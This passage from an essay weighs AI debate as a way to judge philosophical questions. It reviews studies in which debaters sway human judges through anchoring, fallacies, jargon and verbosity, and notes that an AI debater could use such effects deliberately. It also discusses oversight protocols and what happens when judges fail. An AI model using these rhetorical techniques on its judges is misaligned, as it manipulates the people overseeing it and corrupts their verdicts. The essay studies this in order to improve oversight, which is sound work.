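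Later work on expertise is mixed. *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* (Daily Nous) reports that professional philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at ignoring associations of a word that do not fit its context, but no less prone to a bias in which a word's most prominent sense colours how people understand a sentence. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) used a knowledge test to identify experts on free will, and found that extraversion, a partly inherited personality trait, influenced their judgements too.

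An AI debater could use these effects deliberately, for example by describing Push first if it wants the judge to treat Push and Switch alike. Its opponent can warn the judge, but the philosophers who already knew about such effects were no less subject to them.

### Rhetoric that moves a judge

Philosophers answering a survey have no debater trying to influence them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether one side in an AI debate can gain votes through rhetoric alone. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most suspected. Both debaters had the same facts and could not invent new ones. The judge had not read the story.

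Each debate had six turns. The debaters first described the case, then made their accusations and then rebutted each other. The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each story and then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to use one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which keeps bringing the argument back to the facts that the judge heard first
- fallacies, such as offering two options when there are more
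- jargon, which makes an argument sound expert without adding to it
- verbosity, which adds words and supporting detail without changing the main argument.

They applied each technique to each side twice. With four stories, this made 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit. The table shows how often they voted for side A, which always spoke first.

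| Side using a technique | Judges | Votes for side A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| A | 148 | 66.9% |
| B | 149 | 49.7% |

On average, the techniques moved votes towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), half the gap between the last two rows. Compared with ordinary debates, side B did about 21 points better when it used a technique, but side A did slightly worse. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so A's small loss may be due to chance. The experiment shows that it matters which side uses a technique, but it is unclear whether both sides gain.

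It also cannot show which techniques work. The estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but none was statistically significant on its own, because fewer than 80 people judged each technique.

Only 30 per cent of judges correctly said which side was using a technique. Those who did were less likely to vote for that side (48 per cent, compared with 63 per cent of the others), but they were no better at finding the culprit. This makes sense because the techniques supported the true side as often as the false one, so a judge who marks down a debater for jargon will sometimes mark down the side that is right. Neither experience of judging debates nor familiarity with the technique protected judges.

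Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the true side spoke first in the same two stories throughout, and those stories may have been easier.

Three features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about a well-run AI debate. The judges were members of the public, and a philosopher might be harder to impress with jargon. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the technique and moved none away, so the human judges saw only rewrites that had already worked on an AI judge. Most importantly, the researchers left the other side's turns unchanged. The opponent was still answering the original argument and could not point out, for example, that the new version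 was a long way of repeating one weak point. AI debate relies on such replies, so 8.6 points may overstate the effect in a real debate. However, the researchers chose the techniques by hand, and debaters trained on thousands of votes could find more effective ones.

Even without any technique, judges did little better than chance, with about 52 per cent identifying the culprit across all the debates. The researchers had picked tempting false suspects, but judges of philosophy also have to resist appealing false answers.

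### Judges who already have an opinion

Someone who judges a debate about free will or a god almost certainly has an opinion on the question beforehand, whereas few people had one about the detective stories. The experiments closest to this situation use factual questions on which people hold strong views.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two GPT-4o debaters cited sources over three rounds, and the judge could question them. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. In consultancy, where judges heard from a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

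Debate helped the two groups about equally. Mainstream judges improved from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent and sceptics from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 points for mainstream judges but only a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptics. That difference arose mainly because the adviser misled mainstream judges more than it misled sceptics.

This is the best evidence against the claim that people just vote for what they already believe, and the more recent experiment by Carro and colleagues also counts against it. They chose topics so that about half of their judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed, and debate still made the judges more accurate.

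Strong opinions were harder to correct, however. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one 61.5 per cent of the time if they had little confidence in their answer, and 33.3 per cent of the time if they were highly confident. People often hold moral convictions at least as firmly as their opinions about masks, and a debater cannot cite a medical journal to show that a moral conviction is false.

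A judge's confidence after the debate is an unreliable guide to accuracy. Among the judges Carro and colleagues tested, 61.3 per cent were right overall, rising to 74.0 per cent among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. But in the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

People may also be biased towards an answer because an AI system gave it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

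1. They said how likely each answer was.
2. They saw GPT-4's answer and its explanation, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always.
3. They revised their estimate.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI.
5. They gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Half of the participants also had a list of research suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer. They were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without the list 74 per cent, so the participants' research made them no more accurate than accepting GPT-4's answers would have.

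When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after their research. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. But they were not specialists, and many of the suggested lines of research were unlikely to reveal the mistake. The research still had some value, because confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-round debates, in which an opponent would have looked for the contradiction for the participants. Their preliminary experiment came closer to this, because some participants saw a short argument for each answer before deciding. They were right 73 per cent of the time, while the older model that wrote the arguments was right 75 per cent of the time on its own.

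This bias is a particular risk for a reader who learns a system's answer to a philosophical question before reading the debate. A reader who looks up whether physicalism is true will find respectable philosophers who agree with the system, whichever answer it gave, whereas one who looks up a legal question may at least find a statute that contradicts the answer.

### A threshold of ability

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that debate amplifies a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to correct the bias when someone points it out will become more accurate. But if the judge welcomes statements that reinforce the bias, debaters will be rewarded for making them, and the debates will become more biased. Debate would therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability.

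The formula for the bottleneck has such a threshold at j = 50 per cent. Suppose the decisive point is so unwelcome that a judge who hears it votes for the right side only 40 per cent of the time. Replacing human debaters with AI debaters who always find the point then lowers the chance of a right verdict from 45 to 40 per cent. Training can turn a judge's slight lean into a debater's consistent behaviour. If the true answer wins 52 per cent of the time, a debater that chooses its own answer gets slightly more reward for the true one, and may eventually always give it. At 48 per cent, the same training favours the false answer.

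Irving and Askell present the threshold as an intuition. They warn that the range between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, and that the threshold could vary by question.

AI judges have shown some of the predicted pattern. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a topic. In one set of panels, debate raised the accuracy of judges with true beliefs from 91.2 to 97.1 per cent and lowered the accuracy of those with false beliefs from 10.9 to 3.9 per cent. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro was given false beliefs, debate raised its accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. Instructing a model to believe something is also a poor substitute for a conviction a person has held for years.

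The COVID-19 sceptics became more accurate, so people seem to be above the threshold on at least some factual disputes. In philosophy, the same judge could be above it at one point in a debate and below it at the next. Most people can see that a conclusion does not follow once someone gives them a clear counterexample. But if the repugnant conclusion is true, most judges would be below the threshold on the premise that matters, and they could not tell, because a false conviction feels the same as a true one.

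### Is judging easier than the record suggests?

Defenders of AI debate can reply that the bottleneck claim underestimates people. A good test of their replies is a case where the judges know all the facts but have conflicting intuitions. Suppose two judges are considering Push. One thinks it wrong to use the hiker's death as a means, even to save five people. The other thinks five lives outweigh one, however that one person dies.

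#### Recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it

Irving and Askell point out that judges may be able to follow and check arguments they could not have thought of. Gettier's paper is an example from philosophy. Hardly anyone had thought of a case like his, but most readers could see that it was a problem for the old definition of knowledge. If human philosophy has lacked people who can produce such arguments, rather than people who can recognise them, AI debaters could supply the missing arguments.

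Gettier's readers recognised the problem because they already shared an intuition that a lucky true belief isn't knowledge. The judges of Push have no shared intuition for a debater to appeal to. If a debater invented a new case in which someone uses a death as a means, both judges could find it clever and relevant, but the first would probably call the act wrong and the second would probably call it right, so they could still vote for different sides.

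#### Judges have to decide only small steps

In a debate, each side can press the other on one disputed detail at a time. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each can show the judge a single pixel at the end. In one example, the honest player points to a floppy ear. The liar calls it a cat's pointed ear, then has to explain why there are bricks where the cat's head should be. The liar says the animal is behind the bricks, but resigns when the honest player points to a spot where there should be an edge and there isn't one. In informal play, the honest player usually won.

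Small steps still fail if the judge misunderstands the question. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, the judge believed the lying debater because of a misunderstanding that the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions.

A debater can make some progress with Push by taking smaller steps, such as asking the first judge whether the objection is to using a death as a means or to the violence of shoving someone. Drop separates the two because it uses a death as a means without physical contact. In the 2015 experiment, the average ratings were 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch, so replacing the shove with a lever removed about half of the gap between Push and Switch. A judge who decides that contact is irrelevant should object to Push less strongly.

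The other half of the gap remained. Drop still uses a death as a means, while Switch causes one as a side effect, and the judges disagree about whether that difference matters. A debater can then ask whether it matters that the victim was already near the track, or that the victim did not consent. The picture game ends with a pixel whose colour anyone can see, but the last question in this debate may be only one sentence long and can still be as hard as the first.

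#### Philosophers have abandoned views for good reasons

People seem able to recognise a better argument at least sometimes, because philosophers seem to have given up some views in response to arguments and not just because fashions changed. In 1902, Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that Frege's system of logic led to a contradiction, and Frege accepted this within days, although it ruined years of his work. In the 1930s, the logical positivists held that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or if experience could test it. Critics pointed out that this principle itself seems to meet neither condition, and few philosophers now defend it.

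In both cases, the objection showed that a view contradicted itself. Judges can recognise a contradiction whatever they think about the subject, so j may be high for debates decided by one. But neither judge of Push has contradicted themselves, so the debaters have no contradiction to expose.

Slavery is a more promising comparison because people gave up a moral conviction about it. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, which almost nobody now accepts. His argument rested partly on the factual claim that such people cannot govern their own lives by reason, which evidence could refute. But many people also came to believe that nobody may own a person, whatever that person's abilities. Arguments may have helped to bring about this change, along with revolts, wars and the testimony of former slaves. Moral intuitions can therefore change, but this change took generations, so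 it is weak evidence about whether a judge of Push would give one up after reading a single debate.

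## Decide whether and how to change the judge

A judge who has heard every argument about Push and still thinks it wrong to kill the hiker may be making a mistake, and developers could look for a judge who would not make it. But on some views of morality, whether the act is wrong depends partly on what people like this judge would accept after careful thought. If one of those views is right, a new judge might be answering a different question, and the answer might be no better.

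### Does the judge measure the answer or help to define it?

If an oven thermometer reads ten degrees too high, a cook can replace it without changing the oven's temperature, because the thermometer only measures the heat. But when a village votes on which colour its people want for a new hall, their preferences determine the right answer, so an outsider with better taste can't correct the result.

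On many philosophical questions, the judge is clearly an instrument for finding the truth. Bentham's Bulldog points out that human attitudes do not determine whether God exists or which theory of time is true. A judge that answers such questions more accurately is a better judge, however it reasons.

Morality is harder to classify. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes one task of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people have ideas about cruelty and about saving lives, and have to decide whether those ideas permit medical experiments on pigs. Carlsmith thinks there may be no single correct way to extend a concept. People could still want an AI system to do it their way simply because it is theirs, even if they can't describe that way precisely. He calls philosophy "human-like" if people would endorse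 it on reflection, and leaves open whether it is also correct in some absolute sense.

Even on this view, a judge's first reaction can be wrong, because a tired or misinformed person can misjudge what they would endorse on reflection. The table shows how the case for a new judge depends on what makes an answer right.

| What makes an answer right | When a new judge is an improvement |
|---|---|
| Facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion | When it is more accurate |
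| What certain people would endorse on reflection | When it is better at working out what those people would endorse |
| What certain people think now | Only when it reports their present opinions more accurately |

The middle row may cover more than ethics. Carlsmith suspects that when science changes people's picture of the world, there may be no true answer about whether an old concept still applies. Whether it applies may depend partly on whether people are inclined to keep using it. Free will could be such a concept if the only remaining dispute is whether to keep using the term for choices determined by earlier causes.

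Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems would find moral questions easier if the answers depended on human attitudes, because researchers can verify what people would care about under other conditions. They could ask an AI judge to predict how 200 people will rate Push after a month of study, then run the course and compare the ratings with the prediction. But they would have to choose the readings and their order, and a different course might produce different opinions. Carlsmith describes an extreme version of this problem. A very capable system might foresee that a person will give opposite answers depending on how it explains the question. Asking the person would not settle the question, because the system's choice of explanation would determine the answer.

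People may also disagree about whose reflection counts. Carlsmith accepts that people might endorse different ways of reasoning even after reflection, and he does not say whose should prevail. Developers who replace a human judge with an AI system that imitates "human" reflection have to choose whose reflection it imitates, even if they never state the choice.

A new judge also needs to be disposed to do human-like philosophy, not just capable of it. Carlsmith, who draws this distinction, expects very advanced systems to have the capability and worries more about the disposition. A system could know exactly how people would reason about the pigs and still reason in some other way.

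Familiar cases might not reveal the difference. Carlsmith imagines an AI system with a concept he calls "schmonesty", which overlaps heavily with honesty. The system would condemn ordinary lies just as people do and differ from them only in unusual cases. He thinks such a system could be honest enough for many purposes, but that difficult borderline cases often call for a closer match to the human concept. Philosophers argue mostly about unusual cases, so an AI judge's sensible answers to everyday moral questions are weak evidence that it is fit to judge a debate about ethics.

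### Tolerate a limited number of errors

Developers could keep the human judge and design a debate that tolerates some of the judge's mistakes. Irving explains that better debaters would not be enough. He regards debate as a shortcut for an enormous computation that would follow every branch of the argument, not just the one the debaters choose. If the people who supply judgements to that computation are systematically biased, its result can be wrong, and a debate that reproduces the result perfectly will reproduce the error.

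In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, proposes a partial remedy. It models the judge as an oracle, a source that the procedure can consult without seeing how it reaches its answers. The proposal assumes that

the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ

where μ describes how often each question comes up. Nobody knows which of the judge's answers are wrong. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it under an extra rule.

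1. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks some questions (R(x) = 1) and leaves the rest alone (R(x) = 0).
2. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may overwrite the judge's answer with any other.

Bob will overwrite the answers that help Alice most. If Alice wins anyway, her conclusion does not depend on where the judge's errors are, as long as they stay within the limit. UK AISI concludes that, when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

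Suppose a dispute involves 1,000 equally common questions, and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. Alice has three separate arguments for her conclusion, and each fails only if at least five of its answers are wrong. Bob can defeat two arguments but not all three, so Alice wins. If she had relied on one argument that fails after a single wrong answer, Bob would have won.

A complete list of marked questions would be too long to write down, so UK AISI suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking it whether to mark each question as it arises. Resetting Cliff after every question keeps its answers consistent. The organisers can test Cliff on questions drawn at random from μ. If it marks none of 300, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it marks no more than 1 per cent of questions from μ. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and UK AISI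 does not yet know how to avoid this.

#### One per cent of which questions?

The more serious weakness concerns μ. UK AISI warns that the questions trained debaters send to the judge could be very different from those people normally receive. For example, hard philosophical cases could make up 0.5 per cent of ordinary questions but 80 per cent of the questions a debate sends to the judge.

| | Hard philosophical cases | Everything else |
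|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary questions | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Share of the debate's questions | 80% | 20% |

A judge who gets every hard case wrong and everything else right is wrong on only 0.5 per cent of ordinary questions, which is within a 1 per cent limit. In the debate, the same judge is wrong 80 per cent of the time.

Bob's power to overwrite answers does not solve the problem, whichever questions the organisers use to measure it.

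- If they measure it on ordinary questions, Bob can mark every hard case, because together these make up less than 1 per cent. False conclusions that depend on hard cases will lose, but so will true ones. The debate can never establish anything that rests on a hard case.
- If they measure it on the debate's own questions, Bob can overwrite only 1 per cent of them. The judge is wrong on 80 per cent, so at least 79 per cent of the answers stay wrong. Raising ε to 80 per cent would let Bob correct them all, but almost no argument could survive that much interference.

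A commenter on the proposal raises an even harsher version of the first difficulty, in which the judge is replaced with an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will ever stop running. The questions relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs. If Bob can choose what to mark after seeing which program the debate is about, he can overwrite everything relevant, and Alice can win only if she can prove her answer unaided. The same reasoning applies to physicalism, since questions about zombies are a tiny fraction of the questions people ask.

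The organisers must also choose a value for ε. Another commenter asked how to check it by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. One suggestion was to compare the judge's answers with those of expert teams who have more time. That may work for an engineering question, but philosophers who took longer over trolley cases were no less swayed by the cases' order and wording. The other suggestion was to raise ε until the debates stop making progress and then lower it slightly. This finds the largest value at which debate is still useful, which may be far below the judge's real error rate.

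### Restrict the questions

Developers can also keep the judge and avoid questions the judge is likely to get wrong. Buhl and colleagues do this in their safety case, which covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research. They expect people to be less systematically biased on these questions, which matters because their argument depends on judges rewarding correct answers reliably enough.

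One commenter on the safety case asked why developers would need debate in a domain where human judgement is good. Debate could still help there because people can be reliable on each small step, such as looking up the version of a software library, but unable to check a whole project.

#### The exchange between Dai and Irving

In 2025, Dai and Irving discussed in the comments on the safety case how far this approach could extend. Dai worried that debaters would ask judges types of questions they had never considered. A judge might give a confused answer or need a long time to think, because philosophy is slow. Irving broadly agreed. He hoped to find procedures that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from those that people usually answer well.

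Dai then objected that human philosophy is path-dependent, meaning that people's views depend on which ideas they happened to accept earlier, and that people who have accepted a mistaken argument are hard to talk out of it. He gave the split between analytic and continental philosophy as an apparent example, and added that analytic philosophers also disagree confidently among themselves and seldom change their minds. He hopes people can still make progress collectively if left to themselves, but he thinks the process is fragile and probably could not withstand much optimisation pressure from outside.

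Path dependence also makes it harder to use human reflection as a standard. If people who hear the case for the repugnant conclusion first end up accepting it, and people who hear the objections first never do, then "what people would endorse on reflection" has at least two answers. Debaters trained to win would learn to present the arguments in whichever order favors their side.

Irving's reply to Dai used Newtonian physics, which remains useful although it is wrong in extreme conditions. His argument has five steps.

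1. People have a theory, A, that works within a limited domain.
2. A better theory, B, works in a larger domain. AI systems discover B, but people cannot verify it even with the help of debate.
3. People still know roughly where they have tested A. For Newton's theory, they know the range of energies and distances.
4. A debater can therefore argue that a question lies outside the domain where A deserves confidence. This is easier than explaining B.
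5. The judge accepts that A does not settle the question, and the debate avoids a false answer.

Irving says this caps capability, because B is available to the systems but people cannot use it. He thinks people could probably manage with this cap. But they would be in trouble if success required B, for example because AI systems were competing with one another and B gave a decisive advantage. He says he is not at all confident in this picture.

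Population ethics offers a possible parallel. Suppose a theory says that an outcome with more total welfare is better, other things being equal. The theory looks plausible when the same people exist in both outcomes, but it becomes much more controversial when the number of people differs, as in the mere addition paradox. A debater could tell the judge that the theory has support only for fixed populations and cannot settle whether world Z is better than world A. The judge would then rule the question "unresolved", which is more honest than declaring either side the winner.

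Dai doubted that people know the limits of their philosophical theories well enough for this. He asked Irving to imagine a debate-based AI system that answered every physics question with Newton's theory. He expected disastrous results, especially if the system had adversaries. He also thought the theory of rational choice was much more confused than Irving's comparison suggested.

The two cases differ in how people discover the limits. Astronomers noticed that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory decades before Einstein explained why, and they could trust the observations without a better theory. When total welfare favours world Z, some philosophers conclude that the theory has reached its limit, and others conclude that the intuition against Z is mistaken. No observation shows which group is right. A debate about whether a question lies outside the domain may therefore end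 at the same disputed premise as a debate about the question itself.

Irving's approach still helps when people agree that a case is unfamiliar, even if they disagree about the answer. A judge who has only considered fixed populations can recognise that world Z is a new kind of case. The approach helps least when a theory has failed in familiar cases and nobody has noticed.

#### Costly answers and missing answers

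A third participant in the exchange distinguished questions with a ground truth that is hard to find from questions with no ground truth, where people can only weigh their intuitions and decide what they want. The participant put ethics and the theory of rational choice in the second group. Hard-to-find truths are a problem for debate, but the participant expected the problem to appear sooner in technical subjects and hoped the solutions would work for any subject. Choosing a bad way to deliberate about values could lose much of the future's potential value, but the participant considered that a separate problem from making debate work.

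This distinction would simplify the developers' task, because they could improve debate on questions that have answers and leave people to decide the others by some other process. But treating ethical questions as having no answers takes a side in a dispute philosophers have not settled. Moral realists, who were the majority in the leading departments in 2020, think at least some ethical questions have answers. Developers who exclude ethics from debate can avoid taking sides by saying only that they don't know how to check answers to ethical questions.

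Value judgements are also hard to exclude. Another commenter on the safety case suggested that the most important questions for advanced systems will require them to forecast a policy's effects and say whether those effects are good or bad. Even the answer to a seemingly technical question, such as "Is this system safe enough to release?", depends partly on how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. If the debaters agree that the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 10,000 but still disagree about releasing the system, they are debating a value judgement that the restriction was supposed to exclude.

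### Replace the judge

If neither tolerance nor restriction is enough, developers can change the judge. They can use several people instead of one, give the judge an AI assistant, or let an AI system decide.

#### Juries

A jury reduces the influence of one person's mood or misreading, but it cannot remove an error that most jurors share. If jurors vote according to their convictions, the verdict mainly reflects which conviction is more common.

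Suppose 60 per cent of a population thinks it wrong to use a death as a means, and everyone votes accordingly on Push. Two randomly chosen juries of 11 people will reach opposite verdicts about 37 per cent of the time, and two juries of 101 about 4 per cent of the time. Larger juries are more consistent, but they would be just as consistent if the 60 per cent were wrong.

If the aim is to find out what the population thinks, the population's opinion is the standard and the jury is a sample of it. The 60 to 40 vote is then more informative than the majority verdict, which leaves out the size of the minority. If the aim is to find an independent moral truth, a reader should pay more attention to the jurors who changed their minds and to the argument that changed them.

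UK AISI lists how to weight different people's responses among its research problems on human judges. On factual questions, organisers could give more weight to jurors who have answered similar questions correctly, but they have no comparable record for ethics. If morality depends on what people would endorse, giving some jurors more weight also gives them a greater say in what is right.

#### Judges with AI assistants

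UK AISI also describes giving the judge another AI model as an assistant. In a philosophical debate, the assistant could point out that a debater has changed the meaning of a word, or present the cases again in a different order. A person still makes the final decision, which matters if human judgment is the standard.

The danger is that the judge will simply adopt the assistant's opinion. Suppose the assistant is right about 90 per cent of two-choice questions. The judge accepts its answer 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 85 per cent of the time when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then

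0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 87 per cent

which is lower than the assistant's. The judge catches a few of the assistant's mistakes but rejects more of its right answers.

An assistant that gives no opinion on the verdict should be safer. It could check quotations, translate an argument into formal logic or list the premises that neither debater has defended. Its choice of premises would still influence the judge. Two assistants from different developers could each make a list, and the judge would see every premise that either one included.

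#### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a way to train AI judges that could surpass the people who first taught them.

1. Philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on how well they reason.
2. Developers use the grades to make the systems better at philosophy.
3. The improved systems grade the next generation.
4. Each later generation grades its successor in the same way.

The plan assumes that graders can recognise philosophy that is better than their own, as many philosophers can recognise that Parfit's work is better than theirs. Graders are also meant to reward good reasoning rather than agreement with their views. A sufficiently absurd conclusion can still count against a system, since it suggests that the reasoning went wrong.

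Bentham's Bulldog considers two ways the ladder could fail. Graders may reach a level at which they can no longer recognise better work, or systems may become more skilful without becoming more accurate, because an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could reason equally well and still disagree. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people who are competent enough in biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and hopes that people who are competent enough in philosophy would likewise see which moral theories are true. But biologists can also examine fossils and genes, and Carlsmith stresses that ethics never provides such empirical feedback. People can observe which moral opinions become more popular, but not whether those opinions are right.

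Small grading errors could also accumulate. Suppose each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing on sound standards, and no later generation repairs a failure. After ten generations, the chance that the standards are still sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Ruling out repair may be too pessimistic, because a more able system could notice an inherited mistake. But a fault that graders find attractive would spread. If the first philosophers slightly prefer elegant arguments to untidy ones, later generations might learn to make their arguments more elegant than the subject allows.

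The ladder is riskier still if human reflection is the standard. Each generation could extend moral concepts in a slightly less human way, and its successor would learn from the altered version. People could prevent some of this by continuing to grade a sample of the work at every stage, but they would be least able to follow the later stages, where the concepts would have changed most. Carlsmith suggests training and testing systems on the best human examples, particularly those in which someone has to apply a principle to a new situation as it arises. Such examples may show better than most academic papers how people extend their concepts.

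#### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

Carl Shulman proposes choosing a way of reasoning by its record on checkable questions, so nobody would have to grade philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog calls each system's rules for forming beliefs its "epistemic constitution" and suggests that developers could also consult a mixture of the systems with the best records.

Shulman's plan is the only replacement here that tests the judge against answers people can check. It could expose bad habits that also matter in philosophy, such as overconfidence or failing to notice contradictions. Carlsmith also thinks much of philosophy may be an extension of clear reasoning in general, with some rules of thumb, such as a preference for simplicity, from subjects with more objective answers.

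But the record may not show which of the methods that disagree about philosophy is more reliable. Suppose a system that relies on intuitions about cases gets 910 of 1,000 questions about mathematics and the weather right, and one that relies on principles gets 900. In Push, the first system condemns the act based on the intuition that it is terrible, while the second approves of it because five lives outweigh one. Developers who follow the record would condemn the act because of a ten-question difference that may be due to chance.

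A larger gap would not solve the problem. Forecasting questions can show whether a system assesses evidence well, but they don't test whether its moral intuitions are correct. Two systems that differed only in how much they value equality would have the same forecasting record, so the plan would give no reason to prefer either. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that very advanced systems would at least avoid some errors in human intuitions, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because people cannot picture it.

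Bowkis and colleagues point out that when nobody can evaluate performance on a task directly, people have to predict how skills from other tasks will carry over. Dai warns that AI systems could be worse at philosophy than at other subjects because it offers so little feedback for training. If so, their records in mathematics and forecasting would make them look better at judging a debate about ethics than they are.

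Developers could make the test more relevant by using old philosophical questions that science later helped to answer. Kant argued that people can know without experiment that space obeys Euclid's geometry, but evidence for Einstein's general theory of relativity later counted strongly against this. Developers could train systems only on texts written before 1800 and see which constitutions lead them to doubt Kant's argument. There may be too little old text to train a capable system, and the questions that science answered may be unlike those still open. Even so, success on these questions would be better evidence than success at forecasting elections.

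### Change only the part that needs a different judge

Without an answer key, people may not notice that a new arrangement has failed. They can still look for the signs in the table, none of which requires knowing the right verdict.

| Option | Main failure | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate errors | The judge's errors are concentrated in the questions that debates produce | Those questions look unlike the ones used to estimate ε, or Bob overwrites the decisive answer in nearly every debate |
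| Restrict the questions | Value judgements enter as technical questions | The last point in dispute depends on a word such as "safe", "harmful" or "acceptable" |
| Use a jury | The verdict reflects who is on the jury | Juries from different backgrounds read the same transcript and reach opposite verdicts |
| Give the judge an AI assistant | The judge adopts the assistant's opinion | Verdicts change when the organisers replace the assistant and keep the transcript |
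| Build a ladder of graders | Each generation passes on or enlarges the faults of the last | Ladders that begin with different philosophers lead to different answers |
| Choose a method by its record | Success on checkable questions does not carry over to philosophy | Methods with similar records give opposite answers to the philosophical question |

Agreement between two ladders is only mildly reassuring. They could reach the same answer because both used the same underlying model, and AI graders can share errors just as debaters can.

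Developers can also use different judges for different parts of a debate. In the case of the couple whose child would have a life barely worth living, a computer could check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Doctors could assess what the child's life would probably be like. An AI system with a good record at finding contradictions could check whether either debater has contradicted itself. These judges are instruments, and more accurate ones would clearly be better.

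The debate would then still have to settle whether an act can be wrong when it harms nobody. Someone who thinks the answer depends on human reflection has a reason to leave that step to people and report how they split. A moral realist could in principle accept an AI judge for that step, but would need evidence that it gets such questions right, and a record in mathematics or forecasting is not such evidence. In either case, the transcript should show who decided each step, so readers can tell whether the verdict came from a logical error or from the judge's view of victimless wrongs.

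## Combine the differences and test the result

Even with a transcript that shows who decided each step, a reader still has to judge how far to trust the debate as a whole. Counting how many differences favour AI debate and how many favour human philosophy is an unreliable way to do this, because the differences overlap and vary in importance. AI debaters are faster, more numerous and free of career pressures, and they always face an opponent. But they share blind spots, train on the judge's votes and argue before much the same judges as philosophers do. A count would favour AI debate by four to three, but speed and numbers are largely one advantage, and neither helps with a question that more work cannot settle. One serious fault in the judge could also outweigh all four advantages.

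It is better to ask first how each difference would affect the result under each explanation of why philosophers disagree, and then how likely each explanation is.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative guesses. Suppose researchers run many AI debates on one big question, in front of judges who start with different opinions. The debates can end in three ways.

- True agreement: most verdicts are the same, and they are right.
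- Unfounded agreement: most verdicts are the same, but the answer is false or there is no fact for it to match.
- No agreement: the verdicts are divided.

Each weight in the table is the probability that that row's explanation is the main reason philosophers disagree about this question. The rest of the row gives the chances of the three results if that explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Weight | True agreement | Unfounded agreement | No agreement |
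|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor working conditions | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shared faults of judgement | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Premise denial | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| No answer to find | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 0.2225 | 0.3625 | 0.415 |

The guesses follow from what each explanation predicts for AI debate. The first row is the most hopeful because debaters can supply the missing labour, and the second has the most unfounded agreement because debaters can exploit faults that judges share.

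To get each total, multiply the chances in that column by the weights and add the results. For true agreement,

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.2225

The most likely result is no agreement. If the verdicts do agree, the chance that they are right is

0.2225 / (0.2225 + 0.3625) ≈ 38 per cent

Agreement among debates should also change a reader's view of why philosophers disagreed. Shared faults of judgement account for 0.245 of the 0.585 chance of agreement, so the probability that they explain the disagreement rises from 35 to about 42 per cent. The probability that poor working conditions, such as lack of time, explain it rises from 25 to 34 per cent. Agreement therefore supports poor working conditions slightly more than faults of judgement, but faults of judgement remain the more probable explanation.

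The model treats the explanations as alternatives, although several can apply at once. The guesses are also open to dispute. Someone impressed by the experiments in which debate corrected people's false beliefs might change the second row to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Agreement would then be true exactly half the time.

### Why the judge matters most here

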